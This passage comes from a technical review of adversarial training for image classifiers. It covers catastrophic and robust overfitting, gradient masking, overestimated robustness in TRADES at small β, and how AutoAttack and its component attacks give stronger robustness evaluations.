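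In such a network, the attack lowers the loss on some training examples instead of raising it. Training on these abnormal adversarial examples distorts the loss surface further. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Lin also traces the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of classifying the training attack's examples without real robustness, and disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the network's weights during training.

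The remedy in *SORA* is to shorten the step when the loss surface bends. Let g be the gradient at the randomly perturbed starting image and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The method keeps a running average, v, of

sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

which equals 1 if the gradient does not change along the step. The largest permitted step for the next batch is then

min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

At v = 0.5 the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255. Above v ≈ 0.68 it stays at its maximum, which is 16/255 for the usual budget. The method draws a separate random step size between zero and the limit for each pixel value. It needs no extra gradient computations because the weight update already requires a backward pass through the attacked image.

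The cosine similarity between the same two gradients provides an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. An older measure of gradient alignment began to fall at the same point, but it requires extra computation.

A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. At 8/255 on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, N-FGSM had 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% under AutoAttack, while the adaptive method had 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the difference under AutoAttack was much smaller, with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for the adaptive method. The paper used one configuration per method across all datasets, which disadvantages methods that need tuning, but a search found no configuration of the older methods that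 worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

The experiments support the adaptive limit more strongly than the random step sizes. On PathMNIST, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 45.35% without the random step sizes, and to 17.23% without the adaptive limit.

Mehouachi and Jabari look at how the gradient is distributed over the pixels instead. They define a participation ratio

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

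which lies between 1 and the number of pixel values, d, and measures roughly how many values contribute to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d). If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image contribute equally, the angle is zero. If 100 of them account for almost the whole gradient, it is about 80 degrees, yet FGSM still moves all 3,072 by the full budget. In their experiments the participation ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began.

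Their method replaces the sign step with

δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p grows without limit, this becomes FGSM. At p = 2, it is a step along the gradient, so it changes the input only slightly where the gradient is small. No fixed p worked well everywhere. Values of 2 or 4 kept training stable but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD. High values eventually led to collapse, starting at about 16 on CIFAR-100 and between 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10. The method therefore chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. In a shared benchmark of fast training methods, it required 1.02 times as much computation as FGSM training. A version with a noisy start and an additional consistency term reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods, although the paper presents the basic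 method as needing neither noise nor regularization.

These results don't establish the cause. Both methods change the size and shape of the training perturbation, so either could prevent the collapse even if the explanation for why it works were incomplete. The drop in participation ratio may also result from the distorted loss surface rather than cause it.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting usually causes only single-step attacks to fail. Gradient masking is the broader problem, and it can cause PGD to fail too. It occurs when the loss surface near the image is flat, jagged or misleading.

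PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it gets no direction where the loss is flat. Suppose a two-class network scores the true class 2 points above the other on some input, which gives the true class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But the gap is now 200, and the probability of the other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the true class gets a probability of exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes, and PGD can't move from that input even though the network is as vulnerable as before.

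On a jagged loss surface, the gradient changes direction over very short distances. For example, let the loss along one direction be t + 0.1·sin(100t), where t runs from 0 to 1 across the perturbation budget. The loss rises by almost 1 overall, but the slope is negative at about 47% of the points, so an attack that uses only the local slope often steps the wrong way. Taking more steps may not help if they still follow the local slope.

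A loss surface may be smooth enough for the attack to follow and still mislead it, because the gradient leads away from the perturbations that would succeed or towards a low local maximum. This happens in the collapsed FGSM networks, where one full step along the gradient's sign lands at a point the network has learned to classify correctly. PGD exposes that weakness by taking smaller steps, but other surfaces can mislead PGD too.

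Two results suggest masking. The first is a white-box attack that succeeds less often than a transferred one. The white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so the white-box attack is searching badly. The second is measured robust accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The attack must therefore have missed perturbations at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. The absence of both results proves little, since an attack may fail consistently at every budget.

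A tester can change the loss, add random restarts or use a search that needs no gradients, and then discard or redesign any defence whose advantage disappears. Many published defences have failed such tests. Among those that relied on misleading gradients, Rice and colleagues mention thermometer encoding, which changes how pixel values enter the network, and several preprocessing methods. TRADES can also mask gradients when β is small.

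Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known case involving a method close to TRADES. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that penalizing differences between clean and attacked logits raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the trained network with a longer PGD attack under the original threat model, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Their paper, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, also reported that the loss surface around the images was sometimes bumpier and lower than before, which is consistent with masking.

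In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues studied the adversarial logit pairing penalty and two versions that need less computation and use no adversarial examples. They concluded that these two versions only made the attack's search harder. Adversarial logit pairing could add some robustness, especially when combined with ordinary adversarial training, but far less than its inventors had claimed. The result also depended heavily on the settings of the PGD attack, so an evaluation with one default configuration could not have supported the original claim.

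### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs seldom harm test accuracy much in ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues found that they can lower robust test accuracy in adversarial training. They trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

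They found similar declines across datasets and norms:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Robust accuracy also fell with TRADES, from 55.0% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy again didn't reveal the problem. In the PGD run on CIFAR-10, it rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell by eight points.

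In robust overfitting, the network overfits to the training images. It resists PGD-10 on images it has seen but resists it less and less on new ones. The attack is the same in training and testing, so a network that had merely learned to defeat PGD-10 would defeat it on test images as well. A stronger attack on the training images therefore does not reveal robust overfitting, although it does reveal catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM and a random start, reducing the step size from 10/255 to 7/255 prevented the catastrophic collapse, but accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

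Results under other attacks support this reading. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the best and last checkpoints of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between the two checkpoints, accuracy fell by 7.7 points under PGD-10, 8.5 under PGD with 1,000 steps and 5.9 under AutoAttack. The network had become less robust in general, so testing with a better attack would have led to the same conclusion.

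They attribute robust overfitting to training the network toward full confidence in the true class, even on attacked images close to a decision boundary. In their account, the network first learns the easier images and later memorizes the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new images. Two observations fit this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur at small attack budgets, where full confidence is a more reasonable target. And mostly the same images were hard for two networks trained from different seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

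To reduce memorization, Dong and colleagues kept a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalized departures from it. This raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint from 47.74% to 50.59% and reduced the later decline from 5.9 points to about one. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve networks that memorize particular training patterns too strongly. Even if the three share this cause, they require different checks.

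Early stopping is simpler. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, which discards the overfitted weights from later in training but doesn't prevent the overfitting.

Other remedies did worse on their own than early stopping. Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to the end with the best setting they found for each method. Weight decay gave a final robust accuracy of 44.8%, mixup (training on blends of two images) 50.9%, and cutout (masking part of each image) 51.2%, while early stopping gave 53.1%. Wider networks had better best checkpoints, but their robust accuracy still declined afterwards. Adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels helped, but robust accuracy then varied so much between epochs that early stopping was still necessary. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%, compared with an average of 52.9% at the end.

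Stopping at different times can also make one training method look better than another. TRADES reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, which seemed a large improvement on PGD training. Its public code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, this was the best point of a 100-epoch run. When they also chose the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained network, it reached 57.7% under the same attack. A sweep of β therefore needs the same rule for choosing checkpoints at every value, or differences in overfitting may be mistaken for effects of β.

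### Selection with a single attack

Early stopping and the choice of β both rely on a selection attack, and this creates a bias even if every training run is sound. The measured score is the model's real robust accuracy plus the amount by which the attack overestimates it, so choosing the highest score favors models with larger overestimates as well as models that are more robust.

Suppose a trainer compares ten settings with PGD-10. Nine give models with a true robust accuracy of 50%, which PGD-10 measures as 52%. The tenth gives a model with a true robust accuracy of 40%, but this model masks its gradients somewhat, so PGD-10 measures 55%. The trainer picks the tenth. Testing it with PGD-10 on fresh images gives about 55% again. More validation images or more seeds would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

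Trying more settings increases the risk of selecting one that causes masking. If 2% of the possible settings cause it, the chance of trying at least one of them is about 10% with five settings and 64% with fifty. Such a setting then has a good chance of being selected, because masking can add several points to measured robust accuracy and few real improvements add that much.

The SVHN results of Dong and colleagues show how testing with only one attack can make the wrong training method look better. They chose every checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test images and then ran other attacks, including C&W, which directly compares the score of the true class with those of its rivals.

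| Training | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-1,000 (%) | C&W, 1,000 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.51 | 52.22 | 48.66 | 46.61 |
| TRADES | 59.50 | 52.78 | 52.76 | 40.36 |

TRADES leads PGD training by five points under PGD-10, so a trainer who relied on that attack would choose the model that does more than six points worse under AutoAttack. TRADES also leads under PGD with 1,000 steps and under the C&W attack. The choice of checkpoint alone does not explain the large gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy for TRADES, because its last checkpoint still had 57.04% under PGD-10 and 38.88% under AutoAttack. The choice did affect the ranking, since TRADES was 0.6 points ahead of PGD training under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint.

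A large gap between a model's accuracy under two attacks is a useful warning during selection. In the table, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 by 7.9 points for PGD training and by 19.1 points for TRADES. A trainer who records both accuracies for a few candidates can set aside any with a much larger gap than the others until a stronger test can be run to explain the gap. No fixed limit works for every dataset, since the gap for PGD training was only 4.9 points on CIFAR-10. Both attacks may also overestimate a model's robustness by a similar amount, which would leave the gap small.

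## False robustness at small values of the TRADES coefficient

In TRADES, the choice of β can make the attack used for model selection fail. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network many times and found that small values of β often gave high accuracy under PGD-10 but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack. A small β also raises clean accuracy, so these models do well on both measures that a trainer would normally compare.

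### Two training runs with different seeds

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 and a ten-step training attack, and repeated each setting with different random seeds. Two of their CIFAR-100 runs used β = 3 and differed only in the seed:

| Run | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 24.41 | 20.27 | 4.14 |
| Second seed | 28.72 | 10.42 | 18.30 |

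The first network's gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy is ordinary, since AutoAttack is the stronger test. The second network's gap is more than four times as large. The second network looks 4.31 points more robust than the first under PGD-10, but it is 9.85 points less robust under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two seeds by PGD-10 accuracy would therefore select the network with about half the robustness of the other.

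To sort a large number of runs, Li and colleagues compared PGD-10 with Square Attack, the one of AutoAttack's four attacks that searches for perturbations without using gradients. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. When a white-box attack does this much worse than one that sees only the model's outputs, it is a sign of gradient masking.

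The rule is strict, so it misses milder cases of overestimated robustness. A network with 28% accuracy under PGD-10 and 22% under Square Attack counts as stable, although its true robust accuracy is at least 6 points below the PGD-10 figure. The counts of unstable runs therefore include only severe cases.

### How often runs become unstable

On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, all ten runs at β = 1 were unstable, as were seven of the ten at β = 3 and none of the ten at β = 6. Ten runs per value are enough to separate β = 3 from β = 6. If both had the same rate of instability, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The difference between β = 1 and β = 3 is less certain, because a split as uneven as ten to seven would occur by chance about one time in five. The ten stable runs at β = 6 also don't prove that this value is always safe. If a quarter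 of all runs at β = 6 were unstable, all ten would still be stable about 6% of the time.

Whether the problem appears depends on the random seed, which may help explain how it could go unnoticed in a widely used method. At β = 3, a team that trained only one network would have had roughly a 30% chance of getting a stable one and seeing nothing unusual under any attack.

Training more seeds can increase the chance of keeping an unstable network if the trainer chooses among them by PGD-10 accuracy. If 70% of runs are unstable, three seeds include at least one unstable run 97% of the time. If unstable runs usually have higher PGD-10 accuracy than stable ones, as in the pair above, the trainer will usually keep an unstable one.

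Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made overestimation more likely. Both increase the random part of each weight update. Halving the batch size raises the random error in the average gradient by about 41%, and the learning rate multiplies that error. Noisy updates may therefore help push a network into the unstable state, although the counts alone can't establish this. A trainer who tunes batch size and learning rate by PGD-10 accuracy at a small β risks moving towards settings that cause overestimation.

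Li and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They associate more classes with a higher likelihood of overestimation, citing the difference between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class, so the comparison can't show which factor matters. Training on ten CIFAR-100 classes, with 500 images each, would help separate the two. Having few classes doesn't rule out overestimation either, since TRADES had a much larger gap than PGD training on SVHN, which has only ten classes.

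### How PGD-10 selects the worst model

Most of the runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual in practice. Li and colleagues also trained networks with a learning-rate schedule, three for each value of β. The averages on CIFAR-100 were:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 5.6 |
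| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 5.0 |

Training with β = 1 gives almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD-10 would still choose it, because it has by far the highest clean accuracy and its PGD-10 accuracy is within 0.6 points of the best.

If errors on clean and perturbed inputs count equally, the choice of β depends strongly on the attack used to measure robustness. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 7.0 points. Under PGD-10, it raises robust accuracy by 0.6 points, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers perturb more than 92% of inputs. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 19.6 points and the threshold falls to 26%. Of the three values compared, β = 1 gives the highest overall accuracy under AutoAttack when attackers perturb fewer than about 18% of inputs, β = 3 between 18% and 66%, and β = 6 above that.

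Suppose attackers perturb half of all inputs. A trainer who measures robustness with PGD-10 expects an overall accuracy of 45.8% from β = 1, 43.6% from β = 3 and 42.6% from β = 6, and so picks β = 1. When robustness is measured with AutoAttack, the overall accuracies are 33.8%, 40.8% and 40.1%. The chosen model is therefore 12 points less accurate than expected and 7 points less accurate than the model trained with β = 3.

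Choosing β to meet a minimum robust accuracy fails in the same way. If the task needs at least 20% robust accuracy and the highest possible clean accuracy, all three values of β pass under PGD-10, so the trainer chooses β = 1. Under AutoAttack, β = 1 falls below 20% and β = 3 is the right choice. If the task also needs at least 60% clean accuracy, none of the three values qualifies under AutoAttack, but β = 1 still appears to qualify under PGD-10.

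Li and colleagues did not carry out this selection themselves, and the calculation rests on averages of only three runs. Still, since accuracy can't be negative, the average at β = 1 means that no single run there can have exceeded 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, even if the other two had zero. All three were therefore well below the averages at β = 3 and β = 6.

### FOSC and gradient similarity

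During training, the KL term in TRADES measures only the divergence that the attack finds. The network can lower this term by making stable predictions throughout the budget, which is the goal, or by developing a loss surface on which the attack's search fails. Both reduce the loss in the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient masking causes the overestimation of robustness, and they support this with two measurements of the attack.

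The first is the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the attack could have gone. Let x be the original image, x′ the point where the attack stopped, and g the gradient of the attack's loss at x′. Under an ℓ∞ budget, leaving aside the limits on valid pixel values,

FOSC(x′) = ε·‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any permitted perturbation could produce if the loss were linear with slope g. The second is the increase that the chosen perturbation would produce under the same assumption. The difference is zero when every pixel value has reached its limit in the direction that raises the loss, and positive when some values could still move further in that direction.

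Suppose an image has two pixel values, the attack's budget is 8 levels, and the gradient per level is 0.03 for the first value and −0.01 for the second. If the attack has changed the values by 8 and −8, both terms of FOSC equal 0.32, so FOSC is zero. If it has changed them by 8 and 4, the second term is 0.20 and FOSC is 0.12. The attack would gain the same 0.12 on the linear surface by moving the second value down 12 levels, from 4 to −8.

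The other measurement, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), compares the gradients at different steps of one attack. For steps s and t, the similarity is

cos(g_s, g_t) = (g_s · g_t) / (‖g_s‖₂ · ‖g_t‖₂)

and SGCS is an average of such values. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the attack and close to 0 if successive directions are unrelated.

High FOSC together with low cosine similarity suggests a jagged loss surface, where the gradient changes direction quickly. A common training attack takes ten steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel value across the whole permitted range of 16/255, so a high FOSC after such an attack is unlikely to result only from too few steps. The two measurements also complement each other. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a sign change in a tiny component of the gradient alters the perturbation as much as one in a large component,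 but it hardly affects the cosine similarity.

Neither measurement alone can show that a model's robustness is real. Where the loss is flat, g is zero and the similarity is undefined. FOSC is also zero, the same value as after a perfectly successful attack. A network whose scores are so large that the gradient vanishes would therefore pass a FOSC check even though PGD cannot attack it. FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling every gradient doubles FOSC, so a threshold that works for one dataset or network needs checking before use on another.

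### Recovery and the noise remedy

In some of the unstable runs, the overestimation went away as training continued with the same settings. A run can therefore look stable or unstable depending on which epoch is tested.

Early stopping based on PGD-10 accuracy may therefore select a checkpoint with masked gradients. Suppose gradient masking appears at epoch 40 and disappears by epoch 70, and PGD-10 accuracy peaks in between. Early stopping would keep a checkpoint from that period and discard the later, more robust weights. Comparing checkpoints with a gradient-free attack would avoid this.

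Li and colleagues suggest changing the settings, retraining with another seed, or adding noise. Retraining is reasonable only if stable runs are fairly common. At the rate they found for β = 3, a trainer would need a little over three runs on average to get a stable one. At β = 1, where all ten runs failed, retraining could waste a lot of computing time.

During training, the noise remedy adds Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC rises above a threshold. This is separate from the very small noise that every TRADES attack uses only to give the search a starting direction. In the experiment, the remedy reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.14 points of the stable seed at β = 3.

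Noise may work because it averages the loss over nearby inputs, which cancels out fine ripples. On the jagged surface from the earlier example, t + 0.1·sin(100t), averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the ripple to about 1% of its height. The ripple's steepest slope falls from 10 to about 0.11, below the underlying slope of 1, so the averaged loss rises everywhere. This is only a plausible explanation, because a real network is much more complicated and training on noisy images also changes its weights.

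A smaller gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy does not by itself mean the network is more robust. If PGD-10 accuracy fell from 28.0% to 17.8% while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 13.3%, the gap would shrink from 14.7 points to 4.5 with no gain in robustness. The remedy is worth using only if it raises AutoAttack accuracy and beats the simpler option of a larger β at equal clean accuracy.

### How far the finding extends

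The evidence that β affects instability is stronger than the evidence for why it does. Li and colleagues varied β and repeated the runs, so the difference between β = 3 and β = 6 is an experimental result. FOSC and SGCS, however, were measured on networks that had already become stable or unstable. A jagged surface would mislead PGD, but these measurements do not explain why a small β would produce one.

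Changing the training attack comes closest to a causal test. When Li and colleagues replaced it, the instability disappeared, which suggests that the way TRADES searches for perturbations contributes to the problem. But clean accuracy also fell, so the new attack may have shifted the balance towards robustness, much as a larger β would, instead of removing a specific fault.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which changes the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, did not help. Lin perturbed the weights to disrupt the shortcuts behind catastrophic overfitting, so a remedy for catastrophic overfitting may not work for false robustness.

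Overestimation must also start to shrink at some point as β falls from 1 to 0. At β = 0, TRADES becomes ordinary training, and PGD breaks ordinary networks so easily that their measured robust accuracy is close to zero, which leaves almost no room for overestimation. Li and colleagues tested β values of 1, 3 and 6, which do not show where this reversal happens, so the claim that a smaller β causes more overestimation holds only over that range.

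All the networks in the study were ResNet-18s, and most were trained without a learning-rate schedule. The schedule seems to have made a difference at β = 3. Without it, seven of ten runs at batch size 256 had a gap of at least 8 points between PGD-10 and Square Attack accuracy. The three runs with it had an average gap of 5.6 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy. One of those three could still have been mildly unstable, for example if the gaps were 8.6, 4.1 and 4.1 points. But none could have had a gap of 18.3 points, like the second seed's, unless another run did better under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. At β = 1, the schedule did not prevent large gaps.

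Results for the usual β of 6 are mostly reassuring, including for a wider network. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10 whose clean accuracy of 84.92% matches that of the original β = 6 model on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under a 100-step cross-entropy attack was 55.21%, only 2.1 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. Papers that keep β = 6 throughout, such as *SORA*, are therefore at less risk of false robustness than papers that fix β at 1.

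Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test on wide networks at small β. The 1,000-step PGD result for the original WRN-34-10 at β = 1 does not rule out false robustness, because the longer attack could miss the same perturbations as the shorter one.

The same doubt applies to the 2019 sweep, which used only PGD-20 to test ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. If PGD-20 overestimated robustness more at lower β, raising β improved robustness more than the sweep showed. For example, if it overstated robust accuracy by 3 points more at β = 1 than at β = 2, raising β from 1 to 2 would gain 6.54 points of robust accuracy instead of 3.54. The change would then improve overall accuracy once attackers perturbed more than 21% of inputs, instead of 34%. No AutoAttack results are available for those networks to check whether this happened, and overestimation was less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

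In earlier work, Dong and colleagues trained networks on images with completely random labels and found that TRADES could still converge while PGD training suffered from unstable gradients. This result is compatible with the claim that TRADES is unstable. They were studying whether training could fit the labels at all, and a training run can converge smoothly and still produce a network on which PGD fails to find adversarial examples.

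### Publication status and later work

The study appears to be a preprint that has not passed peer review, although Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites it as a 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations paper. The senior author, Shang-Tse Chen, does not include it among the refereed papers on his National Taiwan University page, which runs to September 2026, and the bibliography page *Shang-Tse Chen* lists it only as a 2024 preprint. No independent replication has turned up, so the counts of unstable runs rest on one team's work.

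Talluri accepts the finding without repeating the training runs. His paper presents a software framework for testing robustness and lists the stability of TRADES under default settings among the assumptions that researchers have not properly checked. The concern is reasonable for small batches or high learning rates, but the ten stable runs at β = 6 are some evidence for the usual coefficient.

The framework also includes a check called FOSC, but this is a different quantity from the one Li and colleagues used. Talluri defines it as the average ℓ2 length of the loss gradient over the images and treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of gradient masking. This definition leaves out how far the attack has moved within the budget. An attack that has pushed every pixel value to the best limit has a FOSC of zero under the formula above, but can still fail Talluri's check because the gradient is large.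 A network with vanishing gradients would pass the check.

Talluri reports that the framework, which combines this check with other signals, detected 92% of twelve configurations known to mask gradients. But he chose the 0.1 threshold to perform well on known cases of this kind, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how the check would do on new ones. Among ten published CIFAR-10 models, the check flagged two, with robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Because both accuracies come from the stronger test, they don't show that PGD had overestimated either model's robustness. Talluri did not apply the check to the networks that Li and colleagues trained, so it is unknown whether it would catch an unstable TRADES run.

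## Testing against stronger attacks of the same size

A weak attack can reverse which coefficient looks better. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps of PGD, the β = 6 network had 56.43% accuracy and the β = 1 network had 48.90%. Under the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, the β = 6 network had 81.24% and the β = 1 network had 84.03%. The β = 1 network also had higher clean accuracy, so testing only with C&W would have given no reason to choose β = 6.

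Like the L-BFGS attack, the C&W test gave the wrong ranking because it found few adversarial examples. It lowered accuracy by only 4.61 points at β = 1 and 3.68 points at β = 6. PGD lowered accuracy by 39.74 and 28.49 points with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

A tester can look for such errors by running stronger attacks, from changes to PGD that need little extra compute up to AutoAttack, while keeping the norm and perturbation budget fixed. If the budget also grows, accuracy may fall only because the attack can make larger perturbations.

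### More steps, restarts and step sizes

Croce and Hein attacked the original β = 6 network with several methods, and their results can be set beside those of Zhang and colleagues. Steps are per image:

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 20 | 56.61 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 56.43 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 55.28 |
| APGD, logit ratio, five restarts | 500 | 54.04 |
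| APGD, logit ratio, nine target classes | 900 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 53.08 |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It found more adversarial examples with 100 steps than ordinary PGD found with 1,000. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 3.53 percentage points lower than under PGD-20. Croce and Hein did not test the β = 1 network, so the advantage of β = 6 over β = 1 under AutoAttack is unknown.

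More restarts can make PGD much stronger, but they take a lot of computation. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of every defence except one. The original test of that defence had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, and left 52.81% accuracy, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack.

Changing the step size takes no more computation than repeating the attack. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. When the budget ε is 8 levels, these steps are 0.8, 2 and 16 levels. A step of ε/4 with momentum gave the lowest accuracy most often, but the best choice varied between networks. APGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks when both maximized cross-entropy.

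Ordinary PGD did better than APGD mainly on networks where the largest step, 2ε, worked best. A step that large can move a pixel value across its whole permitted range, so an attack that uses it is close to a random search. If such a large step beats smaller ones, the local gradients are probably misleading.

### Changing the loss

Changing the loss often strengthens an attack more than improving the step size does. Averaged over the 43 networks, accuracy under the best ordinary version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin loss. Switching from that version to APGD lowered accuracy with cross-entropy by only 0.84 points.

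The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class:

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong, so it measures an attack's success more directly than cross-entropy does. Carlini and Wagner introduced this loss. Since it worked well inside PGD, the weak C&W result against TRADES probably comes from how the attack was run and not from its loss.

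The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Suppose the true class has a score of 5 and the next two classes have 4 and 1. The margin is −1 and the DLR is −0.25. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin to −100 but leaves the DLR at −0.25. A network therefore cannot weaken an attack that uses the DLR by producing very large scores, although such scores can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

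The choice of loss made a large difference for one 2019 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while APGD with a targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that almost every component of the defence's cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

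A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong answer and then repeats the search for other wrong classes. For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the original one can cancel the numerator. If the true class has the highest score and the target has the third-highest, the original formula always gives −1, so its gradient is zero and the attack cannot use it to update the input.

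On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD was stronger than untargeted APGD on 35 of 36 networks. On one of them it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran once for each of nine target classes and the untargeted attack had five restarts. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually stronger.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

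AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one attacks only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD-CE maximizes cross-entropy in a single run of 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD maximizes the targeted DLR in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
3. Targeted FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again in nine runs of 100 steps. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
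4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the network's output scores.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε to explore the permitted set, then shortens the step when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

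- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The attack kept the same step size at the last check and has not improved on its best loss since then.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8 levels, the first step is 16 levels. If only 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, APGD halves the step to 8 levels. If every check halves the step, the final step is one sixteenth of a level. The timing of the checks depends on the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer before narrowing the search.

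FAB looks for the nearest decision boundary rather than the highest loss within the budget, as PGD does. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and the target class by a flat surface. AutoAttack uses the targeted version because the untargeted one needs the gradient of every class's score, which takes too much time and memory on datasets with many classes.

With a limit of nine targets, the two targeted attacks try every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. Both could miss an adversarial example that the model assigns to one of the remaining 90 classes, although the other two attacks might still find it.

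### Why every attack has to fail

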